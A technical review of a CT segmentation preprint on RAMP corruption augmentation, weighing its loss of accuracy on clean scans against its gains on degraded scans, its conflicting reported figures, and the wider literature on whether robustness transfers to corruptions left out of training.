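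Kang and colleagues also counted which network did best in each of the 39 settings at level 0.15 or above. RAMP won 21 on the five organs and 23 on AbdomenCT-1K. They take this as a sign that its advantage is clearest under severe degradation. But RAMP would have 18 wins just from winning every setting in the six corruption families where it does best on average, so the type of corruption may matter more than its strength.

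### Differences between organs

RAMP's average also hides large differences between organs:

| Organ | Test set | Clean Dice | Corrupted Dice | Worst-case Dice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Five organs | 0.897 | 0.861 | 0.745 | 0.036 |
| Liver | Five organs | 0.908 | 0.857 | 0.590 | 0.052 |
| Liver | AbdomenCT-1K | 0.910 | 0.858 | 0.582 | 0.052 |
| Kidney | Five organs | 0.837 | 0.761 | 0.350 | 0.076 |
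| Spleen | Five organs | 0.823 | 0.711 | 0.217 | 0.112 |
| Spleen | AbdomenCT-1K | 0.808 | 0.720 | 0.181 | 0.087 |
| Colon | Five organs | 0.617 | 0.573 | 0.244 | 0.044 |

The colon has a smaller gap than the liver, yet its outlines are poor on any scan. The spleen is the most fragile of the five. Kang and colleagues suggest that smaller organs, or organs whose appearance changes more easily, remain vulnerable.

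The paper gives no organ scores for the other networks, but the AbdomenCT-1K averages allow a rough estimate of which organs account for RAMP's lower accuracy on clean scans. These averages cover only liver and spleen, so nnU-Net's clean average of 0.923 means that its two scores add up to 1.846. If its liver score was 0.96, a plausible value, its spleen score was about 0.89, compared with 0.81 for RAMP. Even with a perfect liver score, nnU-Net's spleen score would be 0.846. A hospital that measures spleens on good scans would therefore lose accuracy by switching from nnU-Net to RAMP, probably more than the average suggests.

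### How many scans must be degraded?

Suppose a share $q$ of a hospital's scans are as degraded as the average corrupted test scan and the rest are clean. On the five organs, RAMP gains 0.143 on each degraded scan and loses 0.058 on each clean one. Its overall average is higher if

$$0.143\,q > 0.058\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \frac{0.058}{0.058 + 0.143} \approx 0.29$$

RAMP has the higher average accuracy only if more than about 29% of scans are that degraded. This break-even share is the loss in clean accuracy divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on degraded scans. The sum is also the reduction in the robustness gap (0.200 before rounding differences), so about 29% of that reduction comes from lost clean accuracy. On AbdomenCT-1K, the loss is 0.064 and the gain is 0.156, so the break-even share is again 29%.

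If 10% of scans are degraded, nnU-Net's five-organ average is 0.848 and RAMP's is 0.810. At 50%, nnU-Net's average falls to 0.742 and RAMP's only to about 0.785. The intensity network has the highest average when between about 19% and 35% of scans are degraded, so RAMP beats every alternative only above about 35%.

These shares depend on how bad the degraded scans are. The corrupted test scans are bad enough to lower nnU-Net's average score to 0.610. If a hospital's degraded scans were milder and RAMP's gain on them were half as large, the break-even share against nnU-Net would rise to 45%. If they were only slightly blurred, RAMP would probably do worse than nnU-Net at any share. Kang and colleagues don't estimate how common degraded scans are. A share of 29% seems high for routine abdominal CT but could be realistic for a low-dose programme or a ward whose patients can't hold their breath.

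A hospital could also keep both networks and send only degraded scans to RAMP. If 20% of scans were degraded and sorting were perfect, the average score would be 0.850, compared with 0.821 for nnU-Net alone and 0.803 for RAMP alone. Perfect sorting is unrealistic, and nobody has tested this arrangement with RAMP, but clean scans that were sorted correctly would not lose accuracy.

### The case for accepting the clean loss

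Kang and colleagues accept that RAMP isn't the best choice for clean scans. They argue that a "slightly lower" clean Dice may be acceptable in a clinical system if the method substantially reduces the worst failures and keeps performance stable across uneven image quality, because later measurements and treatment plans depend on that stability. They would give more weight to clean accuracy in controlled research settings and to tolerance of poor scans in varied clinical ones.

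The principle is sound, since an average can look good while a few patients get useless outlines. But "slightly" understates the loss of accuracy on clean scans. RAMP raises the clean error (one minus Dice) from 0.126 to 0.184 on the five organs, an increase of 46%, and by 83% on AbdomenCT-1K. On corrupted scans, it lowers the error by 37% on the five organs and by 43% on AbdomenCT-1K.

In the worst case, nnU-Net's Dice score of 0.001 means that it finds essentially nothing, while RAMP, at 0.439, clearly still recognises more. But two outlines of equal size with a Dice of 0.439 share less than half of their voxels, which is too little for planning radiotherapy. A missing liver is also easier to notice than half a liver in roughly the right place, so RAMP's failures could be more dangerous in a workflow with little human checking. Kang and colleagues didn't test how often a clinician would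 catch either kind of failure.

### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or changes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Kang and colleagues ran ablations on RAMP's three stages, the number of corruptions and the probability of applying them. They reported Dice only on clean scans, so the results can help show which choices lower performance on clean scans but not which ones improve it on degraded scans.

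| Stages used in training | Five organs | AbdomenCT-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Spatial | 0.908 | 0.937 |
| Intensity | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Corruption | 0.886 | 0.938 |
| Spatial + intensity | 0.890 | 0.920 |
| Intensity + corruption | 0.878 | 0.930 |
| All three (full RAMP) | 0.786 | 0.868 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the corruption stage is the main cause of the drop in scores on clean scans. The scores don't support this very well. On the five organs, the corruption stage alone lowers the clean score by 0.052, and adding the intensity stage brings the drop to 0.060. Adding the spatial stage, which only flips and bends the anatomy, then lowers the score by another 0.092. On AbdomenCT-1K, the spatial stage accounts for 0.062 of the total drop of 0.086 when it is added last.

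The stages seem to do more harm together than separately. Their individual losses on the five organs add up to 0.090, but full RAMP loses 0.152. One possible reason is that flipping makes an organ's position less informative. On a clean image, the network can still distinguish liver from spleen by appearance, but corruption makes appearance less informative too. Flips alone can't be the whole explanation, because standard nnU-Net also mirrors its training images and still works. The study does not include the spatial and corruption stages without the intensity stage, a combination that would settle the question.

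The network trained with the intensity and corruption stages but not the spatial stage had a Dice of 0.878 on clean scans, compared with 0.786 for full RAMP in the same study. If it handles corrupted scans about as well as full RAMP, most of RAMP's loss of accuracy on clean scans is avoidable. Kang and colleagues could check this by running their existing corruption test on that network.

The other two ablations vary how much corruption the network sees:

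| Setting | Five organs | AbdomenCT-1K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 corruption per image | 0.857 | 0.915 |
| 2 corruptions | 0.833 | 0.878 |
| 3 corruptions | 0.756 | 0.877 |
| 4 corruptions | 0.733 | 0.875 |
| 2 to 4 at random (RAMP) | 0.804 | 0.885 |
| Applied with probability 0.30 | 0.854 | 0.890 |
| Applied with probability 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.893 |
| Applied with probability 0.85 (RAMP) | 0.804 | 0.897 |

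On the five organs, clean Dice falls with each increase in corruption. On AbdomenCT-1K, by contrast, going from one corruption to two lowers it by 0.037, a third and fourth make almost no further difference, and applying corruption more often seems to raise it by a trivial 0.007.

RAMP's central idea is that training on several corruptions at once prepares a network better than training on one at a time. These experiments don't test that idea, because Kang and colleagues don't report the corrupted Dice of the network trained with one corruption per image. They say that combining corruptions "may improve" tolerance of degraded images, which is still a hypothesis. Training with one corruption per image gives a clean Dice 0.053 higher than RAMP's random two to four on the five organs, and 0.030 higher on AbdomenCT-1K. If it also gave most of RAMP's robustness, it would be the better method.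 The same is true of applying RAMP to 30% of images instead of 85%.

### Figures that don't agree

The same two configurations, the baseline and full RAMP, appear in several parts of Kang and colleagues' preprint with different clean scores:

| Part of the preprint | Baseline, five organs | RAMP, five organs | Baseline, AbdomenCT-1K | RAMP, AbdomenCT-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.923 | 0.859 |
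| Ablation of stages | 0.938 | 0.786 | 0.954 | 0.868 |
| Number of corruptions | – | 0.804 | – | 0.885 |
| Application probability | – | 0.804 | – | 0.897 |

"Baseline" may mean nnU-Net's standard augmentation in the main comparison and no augmentation in the ablation, but standard augmentation would then have lowered clean Dice by 0.064, which is hard to believe because it helped nnU-Net win competitions. Differences from the baseline also conflict between the two experiments. On the five organs, geometric training scores 0.028 above the baseline in the main comparison, while spatial training scores 0.030 below it in the ablation. On AbdomenCT-1K, intensity augmentation lowers the score by 0.058 in one experiment and 0.002 in the other.

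Chance in training might explain some of the differences among RAMP's own scores, but it can't explain all of them. In the last two rows, RAMP has the same settings and the same score of 0.804 on the five organs, which suggests that both rows come from one network. But one network can't score both 0.885 and 0.897 on the same AbdomenCT-1K scans.

It is unclear how many scans and which organs the AbdomenCT-1K test covers. Kang and colleagues describe a 70/15/15 split, which would leave about 150 of 1,000 scans for testing, yet they list 1,000 test scans. They also state that the average covers liver, spleen and kidney, but RAMP's main scores of 0.859 and 0.789 are exactly the averages for liver and spleen alone. Averaging over three organs instead of two could explain why the ablation scores differ from the main scores, but not why the ablation scores differ from one another.

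The organ scores help resolve the conflict between the two definitions of worst-case Dice. On AbdomenCT-1K, the worst-case scores for liver and spleen average 0.382, the same as the published overall score. Taking each patient's own minimum would produce this match only if both organs scored worst under the same setting in practically every patient. Kang and colleagues much more likely took the single setting with the lowest average, which isn't the procedure they describe.

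RAMP has the lowest clean score of all the strategies in both the main comparison and the ablation of stages, so it is fairly certain that RAMP lowers performance on clean scans, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The five-organ loss is 0.058 in one part and 0.152 in another. With the larger loss and an unchanged gain of 0.143, the break-even share of corrupted scans would rise from 29% to 52%. There are no confidence intervals or repeated runs to narrow this down. The gain on corrupted scans also comes from only one set of trained networks, but it is large and appears in both test sets.

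Searches up to October 2026 found no replication of the preprint and no published reply to it. The preprint doesn't link to code. Another group could rebuild the training from the printed settings, but would have to guess the Hounsfield range and what the severity levels mean.

### Why training on noise can cost clean accuracy

One explanation for the trade-off comes from splitting images into low frequencies, which carry broad light and dark areas, and high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this split to study why training on noise helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared normal training with training on Gaussian noise. They also tried AutoAugment, a varied mix of image changes that one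 of them had earlier helped develop to improve accuracy on clean images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Normal training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 81.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
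| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Training with noise greatly improved results on noisy images, but lowered them by 2.6 points on clean images and made them much worse under fog and reduced contrast. Noise has a much larger share of its energy at high spatial frequencies than a photograph does, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

To find out which waves a classifier depends on, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images:

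$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ is the image, $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave whose direction and fineness depend on $i$ and $j$, $v$ is the wave's strength, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. The error rate for each wave shows how sensitive the classifier is to it. The normally trained classifier was sensitive to all but the coarsest waves. Noise training made the classifier far less sensitive to fine waves and slightly more sensitive to the coarsest. In a further test with noise restricted to the coarsest waves, the normally trained classifier made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

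Noise training thus teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns. This reduces accuracy on clean images, where the fine detail is intact and useful. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs containing only detail that people can barely see, and it correctly identified more than half of the test images in a dataset with a thousand classes. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes a considerable loss of accuracy on clean images to augmentation that removes fine, high-frequency features.

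The argument should apply fairly strongly to segmentation, where fine detail shows exactly where an organ ends. About two-thirds of RAMP's training images contain added noise and more than half have reduced sharpness, so its network probably learns to rely less on sharp edges. This would explain both the drop in performance on clean scans and the gains on Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise.

Other results fit the frequency explanation less well. RAMP gains on the bias field, a slow, coarse variation, but this may be because it trains on bias fields directly. When Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, so matching the frequencies without the appearance of fog did not help. RAMP also loses on speckle, although noise training helped with it on photographs. This is weak evidence against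 the explanation, because speckle cut the normal photograph classifier's accuracy by 26 points but barely affected the conventional CT networks, leaving RAMP little to gain. Kang and colleagues ran no frequency tests, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven for CT.

### Can the cost be avoided?

The AutoAugment column in the table above shows that robustness can improve without reducing performance on clean scans. Yin and colleagues credit the variety of AutoAugment's operations, and they left out its brightness and contrast steps to keep the test fair. But RAMP's operations are also varied, so variety alone can't explain the difference between the two methods. RAMP's operations may be too strong or applied too often.

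Later work on photographs supports this. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added single waves of many frequencies during training, on top of an existing mix of augmentations, and reduced the classifier's sensitivity across the whole frequency range. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared five augmentation methods and found only a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness. Both could rise, both could fall, or either could rise while the other fell. The dataset mattered as much as the method. PixMix, for example, lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points on a large set of photographs but raised it by 9.9 points on a small one.

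How researchers choose the training settings also matters. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) used an automatic search that ranked training schedules by the mean of clean and corrupted accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best of three runs reached 96.8% on clean images and 91.9% on corrupted ones. Kang and colleagues report no comparable search, and they could not have found the best balance between clean and corrupted performance from their ablations, which include only clean scores.

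There is less evidence from medical imaging. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) trained a network to assess CT image quality and withstand adversarial changes, and found no statistically significant loss of performance on the network's main task, which is finding a target in an image. That task depends less on exact boundaries than segmentation does.

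Phitidis and colleagues come closer with brain MRI networks trained on corruptions severe enough to make an image useless. With four clean images per patient, the Dice score fell only from 56.4% to 55.6% for a plain U-Net and from 56.7% to 56.6% for their own network. Part of this small drop may come from a different rule for choosing the final version of the network, and they trained each network only once. Their method also always leaves at least one of a patient's images free of extreme corruption, so the network keeps training on good data, whereas only about 1% of RAMP's training images keep their original intensities.

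RAMP's loss of accuracy on clean scans could also come partly from too little training. It trained on much harder images than the other four networks but on the same schedule. If it was still improving when training stopped, its results understate what the method can do. Kang and colleagues don't show how the validation score changed during training, so readers can't tell whether a longer run would have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

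## Does the gain extend to corruptions left out of training?

RAMP's main test uses the same 13 corruption families as its training, so the gain of 0.143 in mean corrupted Dice measures improvement on kinds of damage included in training. Hospital scanners can also produce faults outside these families, so it matters whether the gain extends to them.

### Leaving out one family at a time

Kang and colleagues trained a network on 12 of the 13 corruption families and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for eight families. The other five (blur, speckle, ghosting, intensity shift and contrast reduction) always stayed in the training pool. The table shows these results beside full RAMP's scores on the same families, taken from the main comparison.

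| Family | Five organs, left out | Five organs, full RAMP | AbdomenCT-1K, left out | AbdomenCT-1K, full RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias field | 0.782 | 0.760 | 0.883 | 0.821 |
| Compound | 0.818 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.642 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.803 | 0.700 | 0.886 | 0.725 |
| Motion blur | 0.781 | 0.797 | 0.879 | 0.849 |
| Resolution degradation | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.871 | 0.857 |
| Rician-like noise | 0.816 | 0.649 | 0.888 | 0.651 |
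| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.785 | 0.702 | 0.895 | 0.760 |
| Stripes | 0.788 | 0.770 | 0.896 | 0.833 |

Scores on the left-out corruptions range from 0.781 to 0.818 on the five organs and from 0.871 to 0.896 on AbdomenCT-1K. Kang and colleagues point out that performance never collapsed, and conclude that RAMP trains models to tolerate degraded images in general rather than to memorise individual operators.

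The scores are too high to support that conclusion. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, a network scores higher on a corruption family left out of its training than full RAMP does after training on that family. On Rician-like noise, the difference is 0.167 on the five organs. Random variation in training might shift a score by about 0.03, but not by 0.167.

The most likely explanation is that the table contains Dice scores on clean scans. This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues describe the scores as results on the left-out families. Across the preprint, full RAMP's clean scores range from 0.786 to 0.816 on the five organs and from 0.859 to 0.897 on AbdomenCT-1K, almost the same ranges as the left-out scores. The left-out scores also vary suspiciously little. On the five organs, they differ by at most 0.037, while full RAMP's scores on the same eight families differ by up to 0.158 because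 some corruptions do far more damage than others. Compound corruption and Rician-like noise, the two hardest families for full RAMP, have the two highest left-out scores.

The experiment may also have used only mild corruption, since Kang and colleagues don't report the severity levels. On AbdomenCT-1K, part of the difference could come from averaging over three organs in one experiment and two in the other. If any of these explanations is right, the two sets of scores are not comparable.

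The experiment also lacks a baseline network trained without corruptions and tested on the same images. RAMP scored 0.781 under motion blur, while the best conventional network in the main comparison scored 0.876. Under resolution degradation, the scores were 0.806 and 0.870. Even taken at face value, the results for these two families give no sign that RAMP's training helps with corruptions left out of training.

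### What a decisive test would report

For each left-out family, a convincing experiment would score three networks on the same corrupted scans at all five levels: one trained without any corruptions, one trained on the other 12 families, and one trained on all 13. It would report their clean scores separately and repeat the training with several random seeds. The share of the gain that survives the omission is then

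$$T = \frac{D_{\text{left out}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{base}}}$$

where $D_{\text{base}}$ is the Dice score without corruption training. If $T$ is 0, the gain depends entirely on having seen the family, and if $T$ is 1, seeing it made no difference. The measure needs a family on which full RAMP has a real gain, which rules out motion blur.

If the best conventional network stands in for the baseline, salt-and-pepper noise has a base of 0.293 and a full score of 0.702 on the five organs. A left-out score of 0.50 would then give a $T$ of 0.51, which would be good evidence of transfer. The published left-out score of 0.785 gives a $T$ of 1.20, and the published score for Rician-like noise gives 2.76. To reach 2.76, a network would have to gain 2.76 times as much from training without the noise as from training with it.

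Kang and colleagues could also test this without new training by running their existing networks on the simulated metal streaks and missing projections in CT-DegradBench. Neither corruption is in RAMP's pool or nnU-Net's default augmentation.

### Families that overlap

Even with the right scores, leaving out one family at a time would be a weak test, because many of RAMP's families are close relatives. Rician-like noise barely differs from Gaussian noise except in dark areas, as its operator shows:

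$$\sqrt{(x + n_1)^2 + n_2^2}$$

where $x$ is the voxel's value and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent Gaussian errors. For a mid-grey voxel of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the second error only brightens the voxel by about 0.01 on average, so a network trained on Gaussian noise has in effect trained on Rician-like noise for most tissue.

A more basic problem is that the compound corruption adds Gaussian noise of its own. If it stays in the pool when the Gaussian operator is removed, about 21% of training images still contain Gaussian noise, and the share with any added noise falls only from about 67% to 62%. Similarly, motion blur is a Gaussian blur along one axis, so a network trained without it is still trained on similar smoothing from ordinary blur, which always stays in the pool and acts along all three axes.

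A few training examples that resemble a corruption may be enough to protect a network against it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained photograph classifiers on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise. The error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the mixture. Classifiers trained on overlaid, shifted copies of an image also coped better with motion blur, even though they had never trained on it. RAMP's ghosting operator adds shifted copies too, so it may be another substitute for motion blur when training leaves it out.

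Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose a way to measure such relationships. They define a classifier's robustness to a corruption $c$ as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, $R_c = A_c / A_{\text{clean}}$. They then train one network on corruption 1, one on corruption 2, and a standard one on neither. The overlap is

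$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

where the superscript identifies the network. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 if neither kind of training helps with the other corruption. On a 100-class set of photographs, the different kinds of noise overlapped strongly. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, also overlapped significantly.

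Applying this to RAMP's 13 families would take 14 networks, one per family plus a standard one. If the families group as they do in photographs, leaving out whole groups, such as all five operators that add noise, would make more sense. Of the eight existing experiments, the one on stripes is probably the most informative, because no other operator in the pool produces sharp-edged bands.

### Evidence from photographs

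The best-known evidence against transfer comes from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained classifiers from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories. Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But although salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, look similar to people, a network trained on the first had an accuracy on the second close to the roughly 6% expected from guessing.

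They also ran a leave-one-out test, training one network on every distortion except uniform noise and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image it had trained on, but only 11% to 14% on the noise it had missed. A specialist network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the two networks closed at most about 12% of the gap between guessing and the specialist's accuracy. Training on varied distortions barely helped with the missing noise, even though the training images included a related noise.

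Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a more encouraging result. They took a classifier trained on clean photographs and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. Accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise (blur, weather and digital effects) rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

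The 4.8-point gain on the other corruptions is real transfer between quite different types, but it is small compared with the gain on noise. The published averages imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from about 27% to 59%, so the gain elsewhere was about 15% as large. An average can also hide losses on individual corruptions. Yin and colleagues found that noise training made their classifier worse under fog and low contrast.

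Rusak and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the strength of the noise, because Geirhos and colleagues used far more severe noise. The share of clean images may matter too. Laugros and colleagues, who found strong overlap between kinds of noise, left half of each batch uncorrupted. RAMP leaves the intensities of only about 1% of its images unchanged. In this respect its training is closer to that of Geirhos and colleagues, but its noise is milder than theirs. It is unclear whether noise strength or the share of clean images matters more.

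Mintun and colleagues offer an explanation that fits most of these results, which is that training helps with an unfamiliar corruption if some of the training images resemble it. They measure resemblance with the last hidden layer of a trained classifier. For an image change $t$, they compute the average shift $f(t)$ that it causes in that layer's output. The distance from a set of training changes $A$ to a test corruption $c$ is then the distance to the nearest member of the set:

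$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \overline{f(c)}\right\rVert$$

where the bar is an average over random versions of the corruption. They trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine basic image changes. For 12 of 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

They then built a test from ten new corruptions, such as sparkles and checkerboards, that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted their strengths so that a standard classifier had about the same error rate on both tests. The table gives error rates in percent, and the gains are reductions in error compared with standard training.

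| Training | ImageNet-C error | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix, a much more varied method, keeps about 60%. The two were practically tied on ImageNet-C, so a test with familiar corruptions could not have revealed this difference. The result still depends on which new corruptions are chosen. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost no advantage.

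The success of varied methods supports RAMP, because its 13 operators are more likely than noise alone to include something close to a new fault. But variety helps only if it includes damage similar to that fault. Laugros and colleagues tested a classifier that Rusak and colleagues had trained on noise designed to cause as many errors as possible. It did much better than a standard classifier on noise and blur, but worse when a uniform square covered part of the photograph or a uniform border covered its edges. Similarly, RAMP's gains on noise are weak evidence that it would help with metal streaks.

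### Evidence from medical images

Di Salvo and colleagues ran the closest published test for CT, using classification of small medical images. Besides training on all their corruptions, they left out one category at a time, such as noise or blur, and tested the network on that category. The table gives the gain in area under the ROC curve, in points, over no augmentation. RandAugment is a general-purpose method that applies random image changes.

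| Test images | All categories in training | Tested category left out | RandAugment | MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, coronal | 7.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Abdominal CT, sagittal | 7.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Abdominal CT, axial | 7.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Average over medical datasets | 9.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

When the tested category is left out of training, about 43% of the gain remains on average across all 12 datasets, and between 28% and 50% remains on the three CT datasets. On each CT dataset, RandAugment did better than the medical corruptions without the tested category. The comparison slightly favors RandAugment because it includes contrast and brightness changes that also occur in the test. Still, the result suggests that much of the value of purpose-built corruptions comes from matching the test. The task was classification, so the shares may differ for segmentation.

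A comparable segmentation result comes from MRI. *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (2025) tested heart segmentation networks on corruptions left out of training, including ghosting, bias fields and Rician noise. Without augmentation, Dice fell from 0.891 on the original scans to 0.755 on the corrupted ones. Basic augmentation raised the corrupted score to 0.801, and a combination of MixUp with a Fourier-based method raised it to 0.804. Each recovered about a third of the loss. Augmentation that isn't modelled on the test corruptions can therefore recover part of the accuracy that a segmentation network loses to them.

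Two newer studies tailor the training images to CT. Østmo, Wickstrøm and Radiya (2025) argue in *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT and Liver Tumor Segmentation* that intensity changes designed for photographs can cause artefacts and poor generalisation in CT because they ignore what Hounsfield units mean. Randomly varying the display window instead improved tumour outlines on scans with poor contrast or badly timed contrast injections. This fits the similarity explanation, since varying the window changes contrast, but it doesn't show that the method helps with noise or streaks.

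The other study, *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026), pasted real artefacts into microscope images of tissue during training. On images with severe artefacts held out from training, Dice rose from 0.836 to 0.896. Pasting in clean tissue over a similar area, about 21% of the image, did not produce the same gain, so the artefacts' appearance probably mattered, not just the fact that they covered tissue. However, if the held-out artefacts were new examples of types used in training, the gain is evidence of transfer within a family of artefacts, which is much easier than transfer to a new family.

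## How do other segmentation models fare under simulated corruption?

Kang and colleagues' nnU-Net lost 0.264 in Dice on corrupted scans. In tests of other models, the losses range from nothing to almost as much, and a few models score slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. Differences in both the models and the test designs contribute to this spread.

### Noise, metal and motion in a simulated scanner

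Highton and colleagues designed a test that a hospital could run on a product with a few of its own scans, without knowing anything about the network inside. To try it out, they trained public networks to outline the liver or lung nodules and held out 30 scans for each task. They then used a simulated scanner to add noise (seven levels, from 10 to 500 HU), a steel rod in the spine, or a sudden tilt of the patient. They trained a plain 3D U-Net without augmentation, with nnU-Net's augmentations, and, for the liver only, with a narrow intensity window. The degradation scores in the table are weighted average falls in Dice, so lower is better.

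| Task | Network | Clean Dice | Noise | Metal | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 3D U-Net | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Liver | 3D U-Net, augmented | 0.862 | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Liver | 3D U-Net, windowed | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 | 0.000 |
| Liver | nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| Lung nodules | 3D U-Net | 0.751 | 0.050 | 0.167 | 0.037 |
| Lung nodules | 3D U-Net, augmented | 0.700 | 0.046 | 0.143 | 0.023 |
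| Lung nodules | nnU-Net | 0.830 | 0.031 | 0.166 | 0.038 |

nnU-Net lost the least under noise on both tasks, and on the liver it lost half as much as the plain network. Under metal, it kept this advantage on the liver but not on the lungs. Highton and colleagues credit its augmentations, its automatic tuning and its combination of several networks. It also trained for longer and with a different loss function, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

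The ranking also depends on the score used. Highton and colleagues converted the other networks' nodule outlines into boxes so that they could include RetinaNet, which draws boxes around nodules. Under noise, nnU-Net's mean average precision, a standard score for such boxes, fell by 0.085, the most of any network, although its Dice score had fallen the least. RetinaNet's mean average precision fell by only 0.001. One possible reason the rankings differ is that Dice is calculated over voxels and mean average precision over nodules, so missing a small nodule lowers mean average precision more.

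The tilt barely affected liver outlines, but on the lungs it made some outlines worse and others better. When the step in the anatomy fell exactly at the lower edge of a nodule, it marked the boundary the network had to find. Highton and colleagues therefore recommend placing artefacts at random rather than by the expert's outline.

With 30 patients and a standard deviation of about 0.10, the 95% interval around the average liver score on clean scans is roughly ±0.04. The larger differences in the table are probably real, but differences of 0.005 are too small to interpret.

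### What a narrow intensity window does

Restricting the plain network's input to −60 to 160 HU raised its clean liver Dice from 0.808 to 0.908 and its noise degradation score from 0.123 to 0.217.

Windowing improves segmentation of clean scans by increasing the contrast between organs. A difference of 25 HU between two organs takes up 11% of a 220 HU window, but only about 1% of a 2,000 HU range. The window also removes variation in bone and air that has little to do with the liver. According to Highton and colleagues, windowing removes detail inside and around the liver but keeps the liver's boundary, which makes a clean scan easier to segment.

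Windowing magnifies noise by the same factor. Noise of 50 HU takes up 23% of the narrow window and 2.5% of the wide range. Since the difference between the organs grows equally, magnification alone doesn't make them harder to tell apart. The network has trouble because it was trained on images with a clean boundary, and little in that training required it to learn anything else. Clipping adds to the problem. Fat at −100 HU lies below the window, so it is uniformly black on an ordinary scan. With 50 HU of noise, about a fifth of its voxels rise above the lower limit, and an area that was always flat in training becomes speckled.

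A narrow window doesn't necessarily make a network fragile. nnU-Net also clips its input, and its usual range for the public liver dataset, −17 to 201 HU, is just as narrow, yet it had the lowest noise score of all. The windowed U-Net trained without any augmentation, so the risk may come from combining a narrow window with training on clean images only. It is also unclear whether the basic 3D U-Net received clipped input. Highton and colleagues write that they didn't window the liver scans by default, but they list a clipping range of −57 to 164 HU for this network. That range probably belongs to the windowed version, since otherwise the two networks would have received almost the same input.

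The windowed network has the higher degradation score, but its weighted average Dice on noisy scans is also slightly higher, at 0.691 against 0.685 without the window. These averages are the clean Dice minus the degradation score. With metal artefacts, the windowed network is clearly ahead, at 0.753 against 0.697. If the weights favour mild noise, as they do for the lung scans, the windowed network could still be worse at high noise levels. Highton and colleagues show an example in which its Dice falls faster as the noise grows.

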